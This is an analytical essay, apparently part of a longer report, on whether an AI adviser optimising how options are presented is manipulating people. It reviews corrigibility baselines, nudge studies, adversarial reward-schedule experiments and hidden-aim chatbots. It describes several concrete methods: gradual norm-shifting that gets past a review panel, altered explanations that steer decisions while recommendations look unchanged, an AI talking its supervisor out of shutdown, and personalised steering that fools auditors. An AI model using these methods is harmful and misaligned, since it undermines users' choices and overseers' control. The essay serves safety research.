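Suppose someone lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. Byrnes thinks people judge such cases by tracing the action back to its origin. The press seems to originate with the liar, who wanted the result and used Ahmed to get it, so people say the liar manipulated Ahmed. They assign blame the same way. If someone brainwashes a man into wanting to rob a bank, they hold the brainwasher at least partly responsible, because the robbery seems to start with him.

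This works only if the tracing stops at somebody's will. Byrnes thinks it stops there because people picture the will as having no prior cause, which he explains by the experience of surprise. Someone watching a woman pick up her coffee can predict that she will drink it, but not exactly how her arm will move. The watcher treats the unpredictability as part of her nature, not as a gap in his own knowledge, and describes the predictable result as what she wants. Her wanting then seems to begin with her. When people learn of a cause, the impression of freedom weakens. Byrnes says he might feel somewhat "puppeteered" by ghrelin, a hormone that an empty stomach releases and that makes people hungry.

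Every desire has causes, such as biology, upbringing and circumstances. When a worker chooses a flexible pension plan, a colleague may think the choice began with her. An assistant that models her well might trace it to her father's rigid pension, an article she read on Tuesday and the third sentence on the plan's web page, which the assistant wrote. That sentence is one cause among many, and nothing in the chain of causes marks where her own will begins. Byrnes therefore thinks that the better a system can model someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether the system is manipulating her. He compares this to balancing a pile of rocks, where nobody wonders whether the rocks are making up their own minds.

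He also thinks the label partly reflects whether people approve. People tend to call an interaction "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they dislike it, much as someone might call himself firm and his brother stubborn. This fits with the tracing, because people treat a motive they are happy to have as part of their will, and one they are unhappy with as an urge that undermines it.

### Why a rule against manipulation might fail

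Suppose an AI wants to make paperclips, but also wants to follow social norms and avoid manipulating anyone. Byrnes expects it to shift the norms gradually until they favour paperclips, while classifying each step as helpful advice. He thinks people already do something similar. Those who get good at predicting what will move others mostly use the skill, and they call it inspiration or leadership. The title of *How to Win Friends and Influence People* also avoids the word "manipulation", which would put off most buyers.

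Suppose a panel of workers must approve the pension website's page each year, and rejects any page that seems much pushier than the last. In practice, it accepts any page that raises the target's share by up to five percentage points. The share rises from 12.5 to 87.5 per cent over fifteen years, though the panel never approved a page it considered manipulative. The assistant can't change what counts as a fee, but it can change what people count as manipulation, so a rule against manipulation weakens over time. Byrnes isn't certain this would happen, because an AI might notice that it was shifting people's standards, regard that as wrong and stop.

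Byrnes considers whether an AI could be helpful despite having confused ideas about free will, as people are. The moon seems to follow a person who walks at night, and a NASA engineer who has this illusion every evening can still plot routes to the moon, because she sets the illusion aside and uses physics. If an AI likewise set aside the intuitive picture of free will when it planned how to influence people, it would also set aside the idea of manipulation, which belongs to that picture. Its rule against manipulation would then remain in place but have no effect on its plans.

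Designers could also try to make an AI that is bad at manipulating people, like a brilliant engineer with no social skills. Byrnes has ideas about how to do this, but he expects that a capable enough system would work out how to manipulate people anyway.

### What the person would want if the AI did nothing

If no natural boundary divides the causes of a choice, a designer could compare what a person wants now with a baseline. The simplest baseline is what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this baseline in his work on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let the people in charge correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility an AI's one overriding goal. If a manager told such an AI to maximise profits, it would ask over what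 period and by what methods, and would make sure she could stop it at any time.

Such an AI would have to avoid manipulation as well as obey. An AI that talked its supervisor out of wanting to shut it down would never disobey her, but she would have lost control of it. In 2024, Harms proposed a formula that was roughly

- score = power the AI gives a person × similarity between her values and what they would have been had the AI done nothing.

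The similarity runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a conversation about the history of philosophy would raise a person's power from 8 to 10 but leave her values only 0.6 similar. The conversation scores 6 (10 × 0.6) and avoiding it scores 8, so the AI avoids it. Harms pointed out this problem himself and said he knew of no better formula. The baseline also includes whatever other people would have done to her. If a rival firm's advertisements would have made her want a plan with ruinous fees, an AI that protected her from the advertisements would lose points. Harms accepts this criticism too, and has since discarded the whole formula because of a separate error in how it measured power.

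Byrnes thought Harms had understated the problem, because even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied in the comments that he meant only terminal goals, the things a person values for their own sake. His rule allows an AI to tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes her plan to go there but not her values. It forbids the AI from changing how much she cares about pigs by telling her intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then added a note that his objection might be an overstatement.

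Harms's answer allows a lot of good advice. The pension assistant could explain what a 2 per cent fee costs, because the worker already cared about having money in old age. But the answer works less well when she hasn't settled how much she values security. If she learns how many people outlive their savings, she may revise her forecast and also start to care more about security. It still blocks good changes to her values, too. An honest argument that she should care as much about herself at 80 as about herself today would count against the assistant, even if she would be grateful for it.

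Byrnes also objects that his own methods for giving goals to a brain-like AI work only for fairly simple goals. He has no good idea how to make such an AI care about the difference between a person's terminal goals and her plans.

### What she would conclude after ideal reflection

A different baseline is what the person would eventually conclude on her own with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. An AI would be counselling her if it moved her towards those conclusions and manipulating her if it moved her away. Byrnes thinks this idea is worth considering but has several doubts. The process might not have a definite result, and a person with infinite time to think might go mad. Some people might arrive at false beliefs. An AI that served this imagined person's conclusions might refuse to let the real person correct it. His main reason for setting the idea aside is again that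 he doesn't know how to train a brain-like AI to have such an abstract goal.

The baseline also classifies influences only by their direction. Suppose a worker would choose the guaranteed income after ideal reflection. An assistant that lied to her about the flexible plan's fees would move her towards that choice, so the lie would count as counsel. A designer would need a separate rule about methods, which brings back the original problem.

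One commenter describes a proposal from the Alignment Research Center that relies on many possible future selves instead of one ideal self. As the commenter understands it, the AI considers the future person who would result from each action it could take, and acts only if those people, taken together, approve. This could stop the AI from showing someone an extremely persuasive advertisement for paperclips. The person who saw it would love a world full of paperclips, but most of the other possible future selves would hate that world once an honest AI had described it to them.

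The result depends on how the designers count the future selves. Suppose the pension assistant can show a worker any of twenty pages, and one of them would make her love the target plan. If the nineteen future selves who saw the other pages would object, they outvote the one who loves the plan. But if the firm writes forty slight variants of the persuasive page, and the self produced by each counts separately, the selves who love the plan outvote the nineteen. The commenter grants that somebody has to choose sensible weights for the possible actions.

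### Changing her goals as little as possible

Designers could also have the AI keep its impact low, on the theory that changing someone's goals has unusually large effects later. Byrnes objects that good counsel has large effects too. Explaining the true cost of a high fee may change the worker's whole retirement, while flattering her into one of two nearly identical funds changes almost nothing. A rule of least impact would therefore discourage the assistant from explaining the fee but allow it to flatter her.

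### Whether every intelligent system needs the distinction

Wentworth argues indirectly that a precise definition exists. In his comment on Byrnes's post, he suggests that a general intelligence works by splitting problems into smaller ones and giving each to a part of itself. One part could often reach its subgoal faster by overwriting another part's subgoal with its own, but a mind whose parts kept doing this would be useless at complicated problems. Any successful general intelligence must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses, more tentatively, that there is one natural solution, which people may already use without understanding it. He admits that the argument doesn't show what the solution is.

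Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. He imagines needing to dry a wet wool sweater in ten minutes so that he can look nice that evening. The dryer's hottest setting would work but would shrink the sweater. Nobody would use that setting, because they keep the larger aim of looking nice in mind while working out how to dry the sweater. By the same reasoning, an AI should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and avoid whatever would bother her, which many researchers already treat as the obvious plan.

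Wentworth answers that people do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for, so the larger aim can't always be what keeps them on track. Another commenter, defending Wentworth's argument, observes that someone who needs to buy food will accept a plan to set a reminder, but won't seriously consider making himself vomit so that he will be hungrier and buy more. Both plans would influence his future self.

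Even if Wentworth is right, the solution might not protect people. The parts of a mind serve the same overall goal, so a rule for them only has to help the whole mind succeed, and it might let a central planner rewrite a part's subgoal whenever that was useful. But a worker's goals don't exist to serve the firm, and she needs protection most when the firm would gain by changing them.

### Causes, clear cases and judgement calls

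Many philosophers are compatibilists, who think people can act freely even if everything they do has prior causes. One commenter similarly calls an action free when the most important part of its explanation ends in the person's own psychological state, rather than in her surroundings or someone else's scheming. Another describes deception without mentioning free will, as one party saying false or partly true things that predictably give the other false beliefs, which the other then acts on in a way that serves the first party's aims. A system that predicted people perfectly could apply this description, though it covers only deception.

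Byrnes replies that he never claimed every definition of manipulation must depend on free will. He wants readers to treat whether a precise definition exists as an open question. Nobody can define a sock mathematically, but everyone can be confident that the word refers to something real. He thinks nobody is entitled to the same confidence about manipulation.

The compatibilists seem right that prediction alone doesn't erase the distinction. In the invented audit described earlier, changing the target moved 88 workers in 100 away from plan A with one assistant and 4 with the other. A system that could predict every worker's choice perfectly would predict both figures, and could still tell that the first assistant was deciding the outcome and the second mostly wasn't. Byrnes objected that an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting couldn't teach, not that the idea makes no sense.

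A distinction can also be useful without being sharp. Nobody can say exactly when dusk becomes night, but drivers know to turn their lights on at midnight. One commenter argues that influence has clear cases too, such as therapy a client has agreed to. Another answers that quite a few clients later decide their therapist or coach manipulated them, so consent beforehand doesn't settle whether they were manipulated.

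Vagueness is a bigger problem with an optimizer, because an optimizer will find the disputed cases and use them whenever they get better results. Suppose the pension assistant could show a thousand different pages. Everyone accepts 600 of them, everyone rejects 300, and people disagree about the other 100. Suppose also that the designers forbid only the 300 rejected pages. If the best disputed page gets 70 per cent of workers into the target and the best accepted page gets 40 per cent, the assistant will choose the disputed page every time. The designers can forbid the disputed pages too, which would lose some good advice but wouldn't require them to know exactly where the line falls.

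Several commenters favour relying on human judgement instead of a formula. One would tell the AI not to do anything that its user would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases to her. A critic replies that an AI with another goal would look for methods that the user wouldn't object to while they were working on her, even if she would have objected had they been described to her beforehand. The designers could collect the judgements in advance, from people who have never dealt with the AI. Potham and Harms would train AI partly on examples that people have already labelled. In one, a person tells an agent to throw away all the food in a pantry, and it gives the unexpired tins to a food bank. They label this a failure, because the agent was pursuing something other than its user's control.

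Fixed examples can't drift as the pension panel's standards did, but the AI has to apply them to situations nobody labelled. Byrnes, who doesn't work on language models, accepts that people who do will think learning from human judgement is the obvious answer.

### Whether a definition is missing or impossible

Byrnes guesses that manipulation and related ideas have no True Name, or at least none that would be useful in building safe AI. The second claim is weaker. His argument about free will explains why ordinary intuitions make a poor starting point for a definition, but it doesn't show that no other starting point would work. People also had confused intuitions about motion before physicists replaced some of them with precise concepts.

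In the rest of his case, he rules out possible ways to draw the line. The do-nothing baseline and the rule of least impact would both discourage good advice. Ideal reflection might have no definite result, but he drops it mainly because he can't see how to train it into one kind of AI. Someone working on a different kind might manage it. His list is good evidence that no simple formula is known, because he searched the published research for one and had a strong reason to want it.

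To prove that no definition of manipulation can exist, someone would have to state the conditions a good definition must meet and show that nothing meets them all. Van Hees did this for one way of measuring the diversity of options, deriving a contradiction from an example with only four holidays of different lengths. Nobody in this debate offers a comparable proof about manipulation, and people would probably disagree about the conditions.

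A principled line may also exist but be too complicated to write down. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, suggests asking which changes of mind a person trusts in advance. A chess novice can't predict a grandmaster's next move but would gladly copy it if he were playing the same position. People can likewise trust their own future opinions without knowing what they will be. But they don't trust the opinions they will hold when drunk, and many refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more. Demski calls the trusted changes "legitimate", and he expects a full account of what makes them legitimate to be as complex as human values.

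He would train a fast AI to predict the conclusions that a slower process of thinking, one people already trust, would eventually reach. Byrnes agrees that "legitimate" is probably a better word than "not manipulative", but he thinks the word describes a tangle of human wishes without defining it. If Demski is right, an AI might learn the line from many examples, but nobody could check what it had learned against a formula.

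## How far people can be steered with every option left open

The pension assistant raises the share of workers who choose its target from one in eight to nine in ten, but these figures are invented. The closest real evidence comes from ordinary nudges, games in which a program controls the rewards, and chatbots with hidden aims. Most of the shifts measured there are smaller, but some are large.

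### Ordinary nudges

The best-known evidence is about pensions. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its savings plan automatically in April 1998. Anyone could opt out. Madrian and Shea compared these employees with colleagues hired the year before, who had to sign up. Both groups had been at the company for between 3 and 15 months when their participation was measured. As mentioned earlier, automatic enrolment raised participation from 49 to 86 per cent. If everyone who would have signed up also stays in when enrolled automatically, the default determined participation for 37 employees in 100.

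The effect on how much people save in the long run is much smaller. James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, analysed nine American plans and found that automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6 per cent of income, once they accounted for employees often changing jobs and many withdrawing their savings when they do. The earlier example of the annual reviews, in which 91 per cent of workers end up with the target, assumed that nobody ever switches away, but in practice some people do.

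Even at the start, this nudge had a far larger effect than most nudges do. Researchers compare nudges using Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If half of people would choose the target anyway, a nudge with a *d* of 0.43 raises that to roughly 67 per cent. The jump from 49 to 86 per cent corresponds to a *d* of about 1.1.

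Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined over 440 effects from more than 200 studies and found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.43. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* calls theirs the most comprehensive analysis of its kind, but argues that nudging may work much less well than people thought. One reason is publication bias. Suppose a nudge has no effect, and twenty teams each test it on fifty people. One or two teams will get an impressive result by luck, and if journals publish only those results, anyone who averages them will conclude that the nudge works.

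*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data, averaging over several statistical models to correct for the bias. It estimated an average *d* of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. In the example above, a *d* of 0.04 would raise the target's share from 50 per cent to less than 52, and a *d* of 0.14 to about 56.

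*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) lists several well-known papers that journals have retracted, including one on using a decoy to improve hand hygiene.

Government trials give a less biased estimate because researchers can count the failures too. *RCTs to Scale*, by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022), covers 126 trials that two large nudge units in the United States ran on 23 million people. The nudges raised take-up of whatever the government was promoting by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in similar trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication.

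### Why the average is small and some defaults are strong

Most of those government trials tested letters, emails and other messages. A letter works only if the person opens it, reads it and then acts on it. If 40 per cent of people open it, half of them read it properly, and one reader in ten does something she wouldn't have done otherwise, the letter changes the behaviour of 2 people in 100. A default needs none of these steps, since it works on everyone who does nothing. Research on food shows a similar pattern. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites an analysis of healthy-eating studies in which making healthy food easier to reach did more than nutrition labels or attractive pictures.

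According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a recent review, a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours. Employees who mean to join a pension plan but never get around to it are therefore close to an ideal case for a nudge. A firm would probably have less success defaulting them into something they disliked.

*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) responded to the same analysis by Mertens and colleagues, and its title describes the situation well. But an optimizer doesn't need consistent effects. Suppose nineteen of a firm's twenty nudges do nothing and one has a *d* of 1.1. The average is less than 0.06, which a researcher would call negligible. An assistant that tries all twenty on thousands of workers will find the one that works and drop the others. The average is the right number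 for a government deciding whether to fund a typical nudge, but it is a poor guide to the strength of the best one available, which matters more to an architect that can search.

### Programs that learn how people choose

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs, which they call adversaries, that search in this way. They first fitted a small neural network to records of people playing a simple game normally, so that it could predict a player's next move from her earlier moves and rewards. They then used this network as a simulated player and trained an adversary, by trial and error, to steer it. Real people played with the adversary only after it was trained, so nobody had to sit through its thousands of failed attempts.

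The first game was the one that Dan and Loewenstein had simulated, but now 157 people played it, choosing repeatedly between two squares on a screen and earning a cent for each reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, aiming to steer people towards one side. People chose that side 70 per cent of the time, although each side had 25 rewards and both were always available.

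The adversary managed this by controlling which rewards players found. It put the target's rewards where a player was likely to find them, often in a quick run at the start. Once she had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other side's rewards in rounds when she was unlikely to click there. Some players would try the other side, find nothing and go straight back, so the adversary placed that side's reward in the round just after they left.

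As in the suitability test described earlier, the architect shapes the evidence and lets the person draw her own conclusion. But here the player's own choices also limit the evidence she gets. The less she tries the other side, the less she learns about it, and the more sensible her belief in the target seems.

An adversary does much worse when it has the wrong model of its player. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, which chose the adversary's target option 73 per cent of the time. When the same adversary played the network that imitates people, the figure was only 58 per cent. When the adversary trained on human data played Q-learning, it was 55 per cent. This supports the warning from Dan and Loewenstein's simulations that a designer with the wrong theory can lose most of the advantage of optimizing.

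The second game measured lapses of attention rather than choices among options. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The number of rare shapes in the 350 rounds was fixed, and the adversary chose when they appeared without seeing how any individual was responding. It placed more of them towards the end, when people had become careless. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect was modest, but the adversary could change only the order.

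The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units of money and could hand any part of it to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled that part, and the trustee decided how much to give back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as it could and tested it on 209 people. They trained another to equalize the two sides' earnings and tested it on 155.

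In the early rounds, the selfish version returned as much as 75 per cent to a player who handed over very little, to win her confidence. It then cut its repayments sharply, and in the last round it returned nothing. It earned significantly more than either the fair version or a trustee that repaid at random. The fair version left a smaller gap between the two sides' earnings than the other two did. When a player handed over 10 units, for example, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, so that each side had 20. Both versions had the same rules and training method, so the division of the money depended on the adversary's target, which is the pattern the changed-target test is designed to detect.

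### The Choice Engineering Competition

The competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in 2019 used the same two-sided game with real players. The organisers recruited 3,521 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paired each with one algorithm for 100 choices. Research teams could enter either a fixed schedule of rewards or a program that adapted to each player.

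The winner was an adaptive program called RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of its designers, traces the idea to colleagues who tried out early schedules and kept remarking that they had figured out the logic. The designers then built a program around the pleasure of finding a pattern.

At first, every second click on the target side wins a cent. After 11 rounds, a reward takes three clicks, then four, then five, and towards the end the intervals get shorter again. The pattern pauses if the player tries the other side and resumes once she has committed to the target again. If she gets ten unrewarded clicks in a row, the program switches to an easier pattern. The program places most of the other side's rewards in rounds when she is confirming her theory about the target, and leaves the rest for the end.

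Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that the 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, or about twice as often as the other side. This is a *d* of 1.16, which implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so some players almost always chose the target while others showed little bias. The result isn't really comparable with the similar *d* of 1.1 for automatic enrolment. Averaging over 100 clicks smooths out much of the chance in a person's behaviour, which makes *d* larger, whereas an employee either joins the pension plan or doesn't.

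The players earned about 25 cents in rewards, no more than they would have won by clicking at random. Those who chose the target between 40 and 60 per cent of the time earned 28 cents, while the rest earned 24.6. Players had been told to collect as many rewards as they could, but most gave some up to follow a pattern that had no value in itself.

### Models against intuition

*Nature Communications* published two papers on the competition in 2025. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude that designers who use quantitative models of choice shape behaviour most successfully. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues instead conclude that a qualitative insight about people can beat every other entry.

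The case for models rests on comparisons among fixed schedules, while the case for insight rests on RaCaS, which adapted to each player. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the best fixed schedule came from CATIE, a model that combines several habits, including following trends, repeating the last choice and exploring. That schedule did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. RaCaS beat it by about five percentage points, which puts the CATIE schedule at around 65 per cent.

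The gap between models and intuition was also small among the best entries in the fixed track. The designers of RaCaS entered fixed schedules too, based on rules of thumb such as putting the target's rewards early. The better one got about 64 per cent, which *Behind RaCaS* says was not significantly different from the winner's score.

No entry in the competition fills the remaining gap, an adaptive program built on a good model of people. But Dezfouli and colleagues had already tested one in the same game, with other players:

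| | Built on a quantitative model | Built on intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Same schedule for everyone | about 65% | about 64% |
| Adapts to each player | 70% (Dezfouli and colleagues) | 69.8% (RaCaS) |

The two columns are nearly the same, while adapting to the player seems to add about five points. That comparison is rough because the model-based adversary wasn't in the competition. Adapting also isn't enough on its own, since RaCaS beat the other adaptive entries too. Still, the table suggests that the dispute over models and intuition matters less for AI than for psychology. An optimizer can start from a psychologist's idea and adjust it to fit the data.

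### Explanations and hidden aims

An AI adviser can steer people by changing how it explains its advice, even when the advice stays the same. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave people an AI's recommendation and an explanation of how much each fact counted for or against it. In four separate tasks, people judged whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic.

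Li and Yin first recorded how 272 people responded to ordinary explanations and trained a model to predict their decisions. Its predictions were correct between 65 and 79 per cent of the time. The researchers then searched for explanations that would lead the modelled person to an answer they had chosen. In the income task, they wanted people to judge that men earned more than 50,000 dollars and women less. The altered explanation still had to support the AI's recommendation on balance.

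That rule leaves plenty of room. Suppose the AI predicts that a woman earns more than 50,000 dollars, and an honest explanation gives her education +5, her working hours +3 and her age −1, for a total of +7. An altered one could give +1, +1 and −1. The total is still positive, but the case for the recommendation now looks so weak that a reader might overrule it. (These numbers are invented.)

Li and Yin compared 310 people who saw altered explanations with 603 who saw ordinary ones. The recommendations were the same for everyone, but the altered explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair between the groups being judged. People generally didn't notice anything wrong with the altered explanations. When Li and Yin instead altered explanations to improve people's decisions, performance rose significantly in most of the tasks. On the pension website, an assistant could recommend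 the same plan to every worker while its explanations led some to accept the plan and others to reject it. An auditor who checked only the recommendations would find no difference in how the workers were treated.

Chatbots with hidden aims have moved people's stated preferences. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions with a chatbot. When it secretly favoured a harmful option, 62 per cent moved towards that option in the financial decisions and 42 per cent in the emotional ones. With a neutral chatbot, the figures were 36 and 13 per cent. The hidden aim therefore accounts for a shift of 26 to 29 points, less than half the shift in the pension example.

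In that experiment, a chatbot with a covert incentive was nearly as effective without a set of psychological tactics as with them, a finding Shen and colleagues also highlight. This suggests that a designer who removes known tricks from an assistant but leaves its incentive in place may reduce its influence very little.

The belief changes that Shen and colleagues measured with GPT-4o don't seem to depend on one company's model. A smaller replication with 115 people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced almost identical shifts. But people can change a belief without changing what they decide. One statement in the study was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. A person can move ten points towards agreeing with that and still leave her savings where they are. Open persuasion can be powerful too. Shen and colleagues cite research in which chatbots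 that had a few facts about their opponents were markedly more persuasive than humans in debates.

### Whether an easy exit or a warning removes the effect

Libertarian paternalists rely on people being able to leave easily. In the experiments above, people could usually leave with almost no effort, and many didn't. The employees whom Madrian and Shea studied could opt out of the plan, and players in the two-sided game could leave with a single click. Being able to leave did limit the steering, since 14 employees in 100 were not in the plan and players spent 30 per cent of their clicks on the other side. But it mainly protected people who had a reason to leave, and the algorithms worked by keeping people from finding one.

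Telling people about a default has little effect on what they do. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating what medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide. The researchers told some people about the default before they filled in the form, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced people's choices.

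Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) found much the same with real money in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* In a laboratory experiment, 480 participants could contribute to reducing carbon emissions, and they gave more when an amount was preset. The researchers told some of them that the preset amount might influence them, told others what it was for, and told a third group both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the preset amount's effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias* likewise concludes from later research that disclosing a nudge doesn't make people less susceptible to it.

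These results suggest that a government can be open about its defaults without weakening them much, but also that requiring disclosure would do little to protect people from steering. One likely explanation is that learning about a default gives a person no reason to prefer something else. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, found that disclosure did little to weaken defaults, but that asking people to spell out their preferences did weaken them. On the pension website, a notice that the firm had ticked the box would probably change few choices. Asking the worker what she wanted from her pension before showing her any plan might change more.

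A warning can work better if it tells people what to do about the steering. In the chatbot experiment described earlier, labels that named the tactic and the hidden aim removed most of the shift in people's beliefs, though they may not have the same effect on behaviour. The right information would clearly help players in the reward games. RaCaS often left many of the other side's rewards for the last few rounds, and players who were still willing to explore by then found them. A player who knew that each side held 25 rewards, and that she had seen only five on one side, would know to click on that side. The competition's players knew none of this, so its results don't show how much of the 2:1 preference would have survived if they had.

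### Small stakes and simple architects

The reward games paid people 40 cents for taking part plus a cent for each reward. Under RaCaS, the difference between the more even-handed players and the rest was 3.4 cents. A sensible person might not think hard about so little money, and might think much harder about a pension. But the employees in Madrian and Shea's study were dealing with their own retirement savings, and the default still had a large effect, so higher stakes don't always protect people.

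People were also unusually easy to steer in these games. Players had no reason to prefer one square to the other before the start, and the algorithm controlled everything they learned about the squares. A worker choosing a plan can ask a colleague or read a newspaper. But she is worse off when it comes to feedback, because she may wait 30 years to learn whether she picked a bad plan, while a player finds out within a second whether her choice was rewarded.

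The sessions were also short, and one hundred clicks can't show whether people would learn to distrust an algorithm that steered them for months or come to depend on it. Evidence on pension defaults suggests that a large initial effect can shrink over the years, but an assistant, unlike a default, could react when people start to choose differently.

The architects in these experiments were simple by current standards. Dezfouli and colleagues modelled human players in the first game with a network of just ten units. RaCaS followed hand-written rules, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues admit that some of their design choices were arbitrary. They regard 69.8 per cent as a lower bound on what such a program could achieve, though they accept that it might work less well outside the laboratory. Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the best language models of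 late 2026. None of these studies tested an architect that was far more capable than the people it was steering and could learn from records of millions of earlier users.

A more capable architect might not gain much in the two-sided game. Even against Q-learning, a fixed algorithm it could practise on without limit, the adversary drew only 73 per cent of choices to its target. Part of the limit probably comes from the rule that each side must hold 25 rewards, so any architect has to reward some choices of the other side. A pension assistant works under no such rule. It can mention its target plan's advantages any number of times without saying anything good about the other seven plans.

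## Whether a test can tell a self-determined choice from a curated one

Suppose 90 workers in 100 choose plan 7, and an auditor wants to know whether the pension assistant steered them. The firm provides complete records of the eight plans each worker was offered and the one she chose. Perhaps plan 7 has the lowest fees and most workers wanted it, or perhaps the assistant steered them to it and most would have picked another plan from a plain list. The records would be the same in both cases, so any score calculated only from the options and choices would be the same too. Economists call this an identification problem, because more than one explanation fits the data. More records of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the share of workers who choose plan 7, but wouldn't show why they choose it.

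Several of the autonomy objectives described earlier, including option counts, empowerment and the entropy of people's choices, have this problem. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor needs to know what the workers would have chosen if someone had presented the same plans differently.

### Choices that survive a change of presentation

Economists usually infer what a person prefers from what she chooses. This fails if she chooses plan A on one page and plan B on another that offers the same plans. Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) proposes keeping only the comparisons on which her choices agree. Roughly, A ranks above B if she never chooses B when A is available.

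Suppose a worker takes A when the website ticks A, B when it ticks B, and A again when it ticks C. She never takes C, so A and B both rank above it. But neither A nor B ranks above the other, because her choice between them depended on the tick. Bernheim and Rangel prove that such rankings never form a cycle, and that no other ranking makes finer distinctions without sometimes overruling a choice the person made.

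The method is designed for judging what is good for people, not whether they decided for themselves. It still helps the auditor, because it ranks one plan above another only when the way they were presented didn't determine the choice. The more an assistant can steer someone, the fewer rankings the method produces. If the assistant can get her to take any of the eight plans, no plan ranks above any other.

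Someone has to decide which differences between pages are only presentation. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that a planner chooses for the person. If he must give her a red car or a green one, he can ask which she would choose, because the colours are the same whoever chooses. A ticked box is only presentation, because it affects how she chooses but not the plan she ends up with.

Someone also has to decide which pages count. Bernheim and Rangel would leave out situations in which a person misunderstood her options, and they would accept evidence other than her choices to show that she had. Suppose she chooses one thing when the options are read aloud and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, they would leave out the second choice. On the pension website, the auditor could quiz workers about fees and leave out any page that most of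 them misread.

Leaving out a page can add rankings but can't remove any. A firm could therefore make its target rank first by excluding as "confusing" every page on which workers chose a rival. Bernheim and Rangel want people to state such exclusions openly and justify them on objective grounds. Anyone who doubts an exclusion can put the page back and see whether the conclusion changes.

Asking the worker which of her choices should count doesn't settle the matter. Suppose in January she would rather save her July bonus, but in July she would rather spend it. If the auditor asks her before July which decision to respect, she is again deciding in advance, as she was in January, and her answer is another choice that may conflict with the others.

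### Finding the consistent choosers

Most workers choose a pension once, so nobody sees what they would have chosen if the page had presented the options differently. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out what an observer can learn from the choices of groups instead.

Suppose the auditor randomly divides workers between two pages offering only plans A and B. When A is the default, 80 per cent choose A. When B is the default, 40 per cent choose A. If nobody moves against the default, the workers fall into three groups:

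| Group | Share | How the auditor knows |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A on either page | 40% | They take A even when B is the default |
| Choose B on either page | 20% | They take B even when A is the default |
| Follow the default | 40% | Everyone else |

So 60 per cent are consistent choosers, and two-thirds of them want A. The auditor learns this without being able to tell, for most individual workers, who belongs to which group. The calculation needs four assumptions:

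- Changing the default doesn't change which plan a worker prefers.
- The workers who see one page are like those who see the other, which random assignment ensures.
- Anyone who would choose the same plan on both pages really prefers it.
- Nobody takes A only when B is the default, or B only when A is.

The last assumption could easily fail on a website that workers distrust, since some may reject whatever the firm has ticked. Suppose 20 workers in 100 do this. Then only 20 choose A on both pages, nobody chooses B on both, and 60 follow the default. The auditor would still see 80 per cent choose A on one page and 40 per cent on the other. Without the assumption, the consistent choosers could make up anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent of the workforce, and the share of them who want A could range from two-thirds to all.

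The range for the whole workforce widens too. With the assumption, between 40 and 80 per cent of workers prefer A, depending on what the followers want. Without it, the figure could be anything from 20 to 100 per cent. Goldin and Reck point out that, without the assumption, even a majority for A on both pages may mislead. Suppose 55 per cent choose A when it is the default and 52 per cent when it isn't. As few as 7 per cent may prefer A, if 48 per cent follow the default, 45 per cent go against it, and B would serve both groups better.

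That example is far-fetched for an ordinary default, but a personalised assistant could produce something like it. Suppose the auditor compares two versions of the assistant. The first pushes half of the workers towards A and the other half towards B, and the second does the reverse. If everyone goes along, half of the workforce takes A under either version. An auditor who assumed that each version pushed all the workers in the same direction would conclude that every worker chose consistently, when none of them did.

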